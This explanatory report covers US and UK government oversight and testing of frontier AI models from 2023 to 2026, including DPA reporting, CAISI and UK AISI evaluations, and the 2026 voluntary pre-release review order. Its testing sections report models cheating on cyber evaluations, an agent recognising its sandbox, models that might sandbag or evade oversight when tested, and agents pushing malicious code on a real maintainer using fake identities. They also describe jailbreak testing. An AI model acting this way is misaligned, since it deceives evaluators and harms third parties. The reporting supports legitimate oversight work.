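On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The AFP Foundation sued the same day for records that would explain why the administration had invoked the act, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). BIS later described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

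The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the reports regular. A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

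BIS had to ask about the subjects listed in the order but could also ask about others. It proposed to raise the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and to drop the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It also defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning, so companies would have to count those too. A separate survey would cover biology models.

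If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company planning to start a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. Its first answers could have described the planned run and its security, but the company would not yet have had a model to test. If it had finished training in late October, tested the model in late November and released it on 1 December, its next notice would have been due on 15 January. BIS might not have seen the test results until February, more than two months after the release.

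Bullock described the rule as requiring little more than an occasional email, but companies that broke it could have faced civil and criminal penalties. BIS estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report. The companies' answers, including their test results, would have been confidential, because Section 705 forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

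Companies mostly asked for changes to the details. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the information. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted the reports exempt from freedom of information requests and asked whether a company would have to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter.

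Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course. Biden left office without a final rule.

### How many models crossed the threshold

No general-purpose model released while the order stood is publicly known to have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This was largely intentional. According to a Time report cited by Morrison Foerster, a Biden official said the threshold would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation. The threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Almost a year into the order, BIS wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

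The biology threshold was low enough to cover models of the time. In June 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced a protein model called ESM3 and said training it took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

Companies may also have told BIS about larger training runs they were planning, since they had to report once they intended to train. Their answers are confidential. Morrison Foerster warned that some developers might deliberately stay just under the reporting threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in American export controls.

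### The repeal

Before returning to office, Trump had promised to repeal the order. He repealed it on his first day back with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked a long list of Biden's orders. The AI order was item (ggg) in its second section, according to the note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He presented Biden's policies as obstacles to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*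 explained that the advisers had to identify actions that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

Congress could have prevented the reporting duty from lapsing. In December 2023 the Congressional Research Service reminded members that a later president could revoke the order and that they could write parts of it into law, but they did not do so.

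Trump also froze pending regulations on his first day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, by an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, traced the effects on Biden's programmes. The table combines its account with the later history of OMB's memorandum:

| Measure | Status on 20 January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
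| Order to Commerce to require reports on models and clusters | In force, with one survey done | Ended at once |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Frozen, so it never started |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Proposed | Frozen, so they never started |
| US AI Safety Institute | Operating within NIST | Survived under the Commerce Department's older powers |
| NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI | Published | Remained available |
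| OMB's rules for agencies' own AI | In force | Stayed until OMB replaced them in April 2025 |

The repeal did not stop any tests, because section 4.2 had not required any. Companies could continue their own red-teaming and share the results voluntarily. But the government could no longer use the order to demand those results, and it lost the chance to build expertise from regular reports, which Bullock had considered one of the rule's main benefits.

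### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Executive Order 14179 also called for a plan to carry out the new policy. The White House published it in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the plan's main initiatives include removing "red tape and onerous regulations" and supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

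The plan still supported testing. Paul Hastings also lists building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's aims. The plan recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It did not restore the compulsory reports, so officials depended on companies' cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had described a similar outcome as possible after the repeal, in which the administration would keep the Biden policies that supported American leadership in AI and cut the reporting requirements.

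### The Defense Production Act after the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later order could use section 705 again. Before the repeal, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) had ranked the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier AI. In 2026 an article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, considered whether a president could require models to be vetted. It shortlisted three statutes and dismissed all but the Defense Production Act fairly easily.

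Biden's use of the act also mattered in a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic that year. According to another Lawfare article, Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can compel a company to supply goods or services and is much more forceful than a demand for information. Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all, but it did not make every demand under the act lawful. At the time of that article, Congress had extended the act through September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would change the act, including which officials can make the decisions needed to use Title III.

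## The American and British government testing institutes

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models, usually with the developer's consent. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. As of December 2026, neither can demand access to a company's model or block its release.

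### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was first called, in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

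*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Voluntary agreements with developers remained part of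 its work.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new mission. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement included Meta.

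### CAISI's difficulties in 2026

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also describes rapid changes of leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the head of NIST was still also acting as CAISI's director.

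By October CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The name CAISI is still widely used.

The White House has also taken more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics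 fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

CAISI also has a limited role under Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST among the agencies working on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose models, but the National Security Agency leads the classified benchmarking of cyber abilities. Some members of Congress want to strengthen CAISI. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed mandatory testing to NIST standards.

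The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The claim that it had stopped is too sweeping for early December, when NIST's list of the centre's publications included an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and two documents under the CAISSI name. One was a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027. In October the data company Scale AI published a chemistry-risk benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from the company's work with the centre.

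But the public sees very little of what CAISI learns about American models. Every evaluation of an individual model that NIST has listed since CAISI was renamed in 2025 is of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. Most of the 40 or more evaluations completed by May 2026 have no public report.

### UK AISI and the delayed British bill

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the British institute around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and leading companies agreed that states should have a role in testing new models before release. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The AI Security Institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May, when it announced an office in San Francisco.

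Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025. The institute says the change gave it a clearer and more focused remit. Like CAISI, it prioritizes national security risks, but it also studies whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI persuades people and whether models would sabotage safety research. With partners, it has put together £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

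The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about $80 million a year. The institute can therefore hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The British government has promised to make testing binding. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election proposed binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers. Three months later the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The government had not introduced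 it by the end of 2025, and UK AISI still depends on companies' consent.

UK AISI has nevertheless kept its access. It signed new research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. The case for a law is that a company could otherwise withdraw when a test threatened to delay an important product. But ministers may worry that compulsory testing would lead companies to release their models later in Britain, or not at all.

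### A joint test of OpenAI's o1, from access to publication

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. OpenAI had agreed that August to give the American institute access to new models. A separate agreement, signed in April 2024, allowed the two institutes to test models jointly and share access, research and staff.

According to NIST, developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed for tests of dangerous abilities. Otherwise, a model that refuses to write attack code would score zero even if it could write it. Testing the safeguards requires a version with them switched on. In May 2026, a reporter watched four UK AISI specialists use a custom algorithm to try to get past a chatbot's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

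The institutes tested o1's abilities in cyber tasks, biology, and software and AI development. In capture-the-flag tests, the model typically gets tools such as a command line and can process only a limited amount of text. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public capture-the-flag puzzles. The model solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model.

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on 5 December, but did not publish a summary until 18 December. The institutes set no pass mark and had no veto, so OpenAI alone would have decided what to do about a bad result.

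### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download one like anyone else. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on cloud computers and gave it nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit a conclusion. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check that it had set up the model correctly. These are some of the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026):

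| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |

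DeepSeek's model came close to the American ones on the two widely used public tests at the bottom of the table but fell well behind on the two that CAISI had developed. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train for it. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model matched American ones released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The probability that a model solves a task is:

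p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

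CAISI is supposed to promote American innovation as well as measure it against China's, which is a reason to examine its comparisons carefully. But it also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had placed the company's earlier models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

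UK AISI found a similar but somewhat narrower gap. In July 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, in time to inform network defenders before anyone could download the model. They compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards had been switched off for the test.

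The first test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and got partial credit for intermediate steps such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

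The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models tested had done so in six and seven of ten.

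Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. Neither institute could make Moonshot AI change the model or keep its weights private.

### Abilities that a test can miss

The Kimi K3 result shows how easily testers can miss an ability. If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, a team that makes three attempts has a 73 percent chance of seeing only failures. With ten attempts the chance is still 35 percent, and an attacker can make more attempts than that.

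Scores also depend on how much computing the testers let the model use. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed how capable models appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. The software around the model also affects scores. CAISI tends to get lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators do, and thinks the likely causes are differences in instructions, tools and computing limits.

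Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that finds a published solution may get credit for an attack it could not have worked out itself. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as its score, which takes time because one attempt can fill thousands of pages.

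### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Although the institute had tried to hide clues about where the agent was, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

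A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests, or do badly on purpose, and researchers have found that some models can evade oversight in experiments. This is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has the ability to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real, but when a model declines to attack anyone in a test, testers know less about what it would do elsewhere.

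Testers can make a simulation more realistic, but doing so can put real people at risk. During a routine UK AISI cyber test in the summer of 2026, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it, as Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The institute changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Testing a model without internet access is safer, but less like the conditions in which customers use it.

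### Short testing windows

Companies decide when to release their models, so testers often have to work quickly. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release, and the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. CAISI took longer over GLM-5.2. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI finished on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and covered the model's security and safeguards as well as its abilities.

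A government could require more time, but every week of testing costs the developer sales and delays useful products. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the 30 days allowed under Order 14409 may not be enough to identify the risks. Testers could start earlier, with versions of the model still in training, although the final version may have abilities the early ones lacked. They could also continue after release, as both institutes already do. Later tests can catch what the first ones missed, but by then people may already be misusing the model.

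### From test scores to harm in the real world

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a way to complete it. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A bank with a security team would be much harder to attack.

Biology has a similar gap, because a model that answers exam questions well may not help a novice in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and about 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

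This is good evidence against assuming that a model with high benchmark scores makes amateurs dangerous. But so few people succeeded, four in one group and five in the other, that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed, and it did not study people who already had laboratory training.

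Trials like this one come closer to measuring harm than any benchmark, but they are slow, and a company could release several new models before a trial was finished. Governments will probably have to keep using benchmarks to decide about individual models, and use occasional trials to find out how well the scores indicate harm.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Claims that a model is safe often depend mainly on the results of capability tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one such claim in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models might pursue aims the company did not intend.

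METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

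If METR is right, the argument for safety will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else about them changes. A developer can say "our model could not do this" only until a test shows that it can. After that, the developer needs evidence that the model would not do it or that safeguards would stop it, which is harder to get. The review also supports giving outside evaluators access to confidential material, because METR would have overrated the monitoring without it.

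### Faults that testing has helped to fix

Defenders of testing can accept all these limits and still point to faults that companies fixed because testers found them. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by the AI Security Institute in September 2025, describes the institute's work with CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI to find and repair weaknesses.

According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other sites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the institutes' testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

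These fixes were worth making even though the testers could not show that they had found every fault. The same is true of ordinary software, which companies test before release and keep repairing for years. Safeguards appear to have improved while UK AISI has been testing them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But in February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that could still produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

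The defence works best for models that the developer runs on its own computers, because the developer can repair a fault for every customer at once. Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so safeguards for those models have to be in place before release. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on one such safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the data used to train protein models. The method was effective, but further training by a user might undo it.

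## The June 2026 order on voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets AI developers voluntarily submit powerful models to federal agencies for review before release. The review covers only a model's ability to attack computer systems. Sixteen months earlier Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its reporting requirement. Critics on the left and right now argue that Trump's review is compulsory in practice, mainly because of how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks after he signed the order.

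### Why the administration wanted a review

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to a few partners instead of releasing it to the public. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the newest models could also chain several exploits. Attackers often need to do this, for example by using one flaw to get into an employee's laptop and another to reach the company's payment system.

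Such a model can also help defenders find the flaws in their own systems. They benefit most if they get it before attackers do, which is the main reason to give banks, hospitals and utilities early access. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the plan for an order to fears about Mythos and similar systems.

A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that agencies had also become more confident in their own testing. Companies used to guide the intelligence agencies through a model and explain what they expected it to do, but the agencies now felt ready to test it themselves. The official added that the administration struggled to describe this policy because it had come to office opposing guardrails.

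Trump's supporters were divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a Lawfare article. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a White House faction that took the risk seriously. His influence may explain why the Treasury got a leading role in a cybersecurity programme.

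### The draft dropped on 21 May

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called him that morning. Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But he then told Trump that voluntary testing would act as a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed parts of the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it.

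News reports differ on whether the draft review was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a "90-day mandatory pre-release review", and Quartz (2026) reported that developers would have had to give officials access. CyberScoop's sources and Semafor called the scheme voluntary.

The leaked text supports CyberScoop and Semafor. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) quotes the draft, which would have let developers give the government access for "up to 90 days" and ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the final order. The Next Web also reported that Trump had cut a formal power to evaluate models and softened reporting requirements, but PPC Land's detailed account of the seven-page draft mentions neither. The clearest change to the review was cutting the window from 90 days to 30.

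The longer window of 90 days could have caused practical problems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, so officials might have been running several reviews at once. Some in the industry also feared that the longer window would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests, as Britain does.

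### What section 3 says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA is the American signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.

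Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials. Read literally, the clause has the director set the threshold, but it is less clear who decides whether a particular model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the clause as giving the director both decisions. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

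Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for secrets and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get early access.

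The 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The public may have to wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model to themselves.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to license AI, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

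The order sets no passing score for the review and no penalty for companies that decline it. It does not require anyone to publish the results, and developers cannot sue under the order if they believe the NSA misjudged their models.

Other parts of the order explain what the partners are for. Section 2 directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which the White House launched in mid-July. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

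### One model's path through the review

For example, a company might plan to give a new model to its partners on 1 November and to the public a month later. In September it could ask the government whether the model is covered, and officials would run the classified benchmark. If the model broke into 14 of 20 simulated networks and the secret threshold was 10, the model would be covered, though the company might learn only that it had passed the threshold.

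The company gives the government access on 2 October. While officials test the model, the two sides agree on a list of partners, perhaps an electricity company, a hospital chain and a web browser maker. On 1 November the partners receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems. The browser maker finds a serious one and has until 1 December to fix it, before anyone with an account can use the model to look for it.

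Suppose that on 20 October the officials find an easy way around the model's safeguards. They can tell the company and ask it to wait. The company can refuse and release the model on schedule, because the order gives officials no power to stop it. The company could also have skipped the review. But it would know that the government has other powers and may be one of its largest customers.

### The framework that the White House kept private

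The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes only the benchmarking classified, so policymakers had expected to see the rest. A White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

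Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. But a source told Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies joined the discussion of the framework itself. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

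Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials want a version as close as possible to the one the company will launch. Officials from several agencies review the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log all access to it.

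The framework would also limit use of the model by the developer's own employees during the review, a restriction that section 3 does not mention. If the reports are right, the framework would partly cover internal deployment, in which a company uses a powerful model itself before releasing it. Internal deployment is a risk, since an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

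Open-weight models appear to be exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported, so their developers would avoid a possible month's delay. But some smaller companies told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They did not know whether they could choose to submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right groups wanted the framework published.

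The exemption is also hard to justify on security grounds, because review before release matters more when the developer can't fix the model afterwards. American officials can't expect Chinese companies to hand unreleased models to the NSA, but they could offer the review to American developers of open models.

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. One was whether companies in the scheme may share models with foreign governments, an issue that had also worried critics of the May draft.

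### Reviews in practice

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government reviewed before the framework existed. OpenAI had said in early June that it would take part in the voluntary scheme (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). It showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and intended to release the models publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave only a small group of partners access that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

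Accounts of the government's role in those 13 days differ. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent officials a list. But The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If Altman's description was accurate, the government had a veto over each early customer, whereas the order refers to choosing partners together.

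Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. Forlini does not say how long the review lasted or report that it changed the release.

Two OpenAI decisions after August show how difficult it is to attribute a delay to the government. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September, starting with businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It was the first model to cross OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, so the company had its own reasons for caution. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had security concerns (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*). Neither decision is good evidence that the government required a delay.

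The order does not require anyone to announce a review, so outsiders may learn of one only if a company or an official mentions it.

### Whether approval is now required in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that voluntary review amounts to licensing in practice. It cites the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later and the reported green light. It argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the controls are an implicit threat to every later model.

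Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme an involuntary licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

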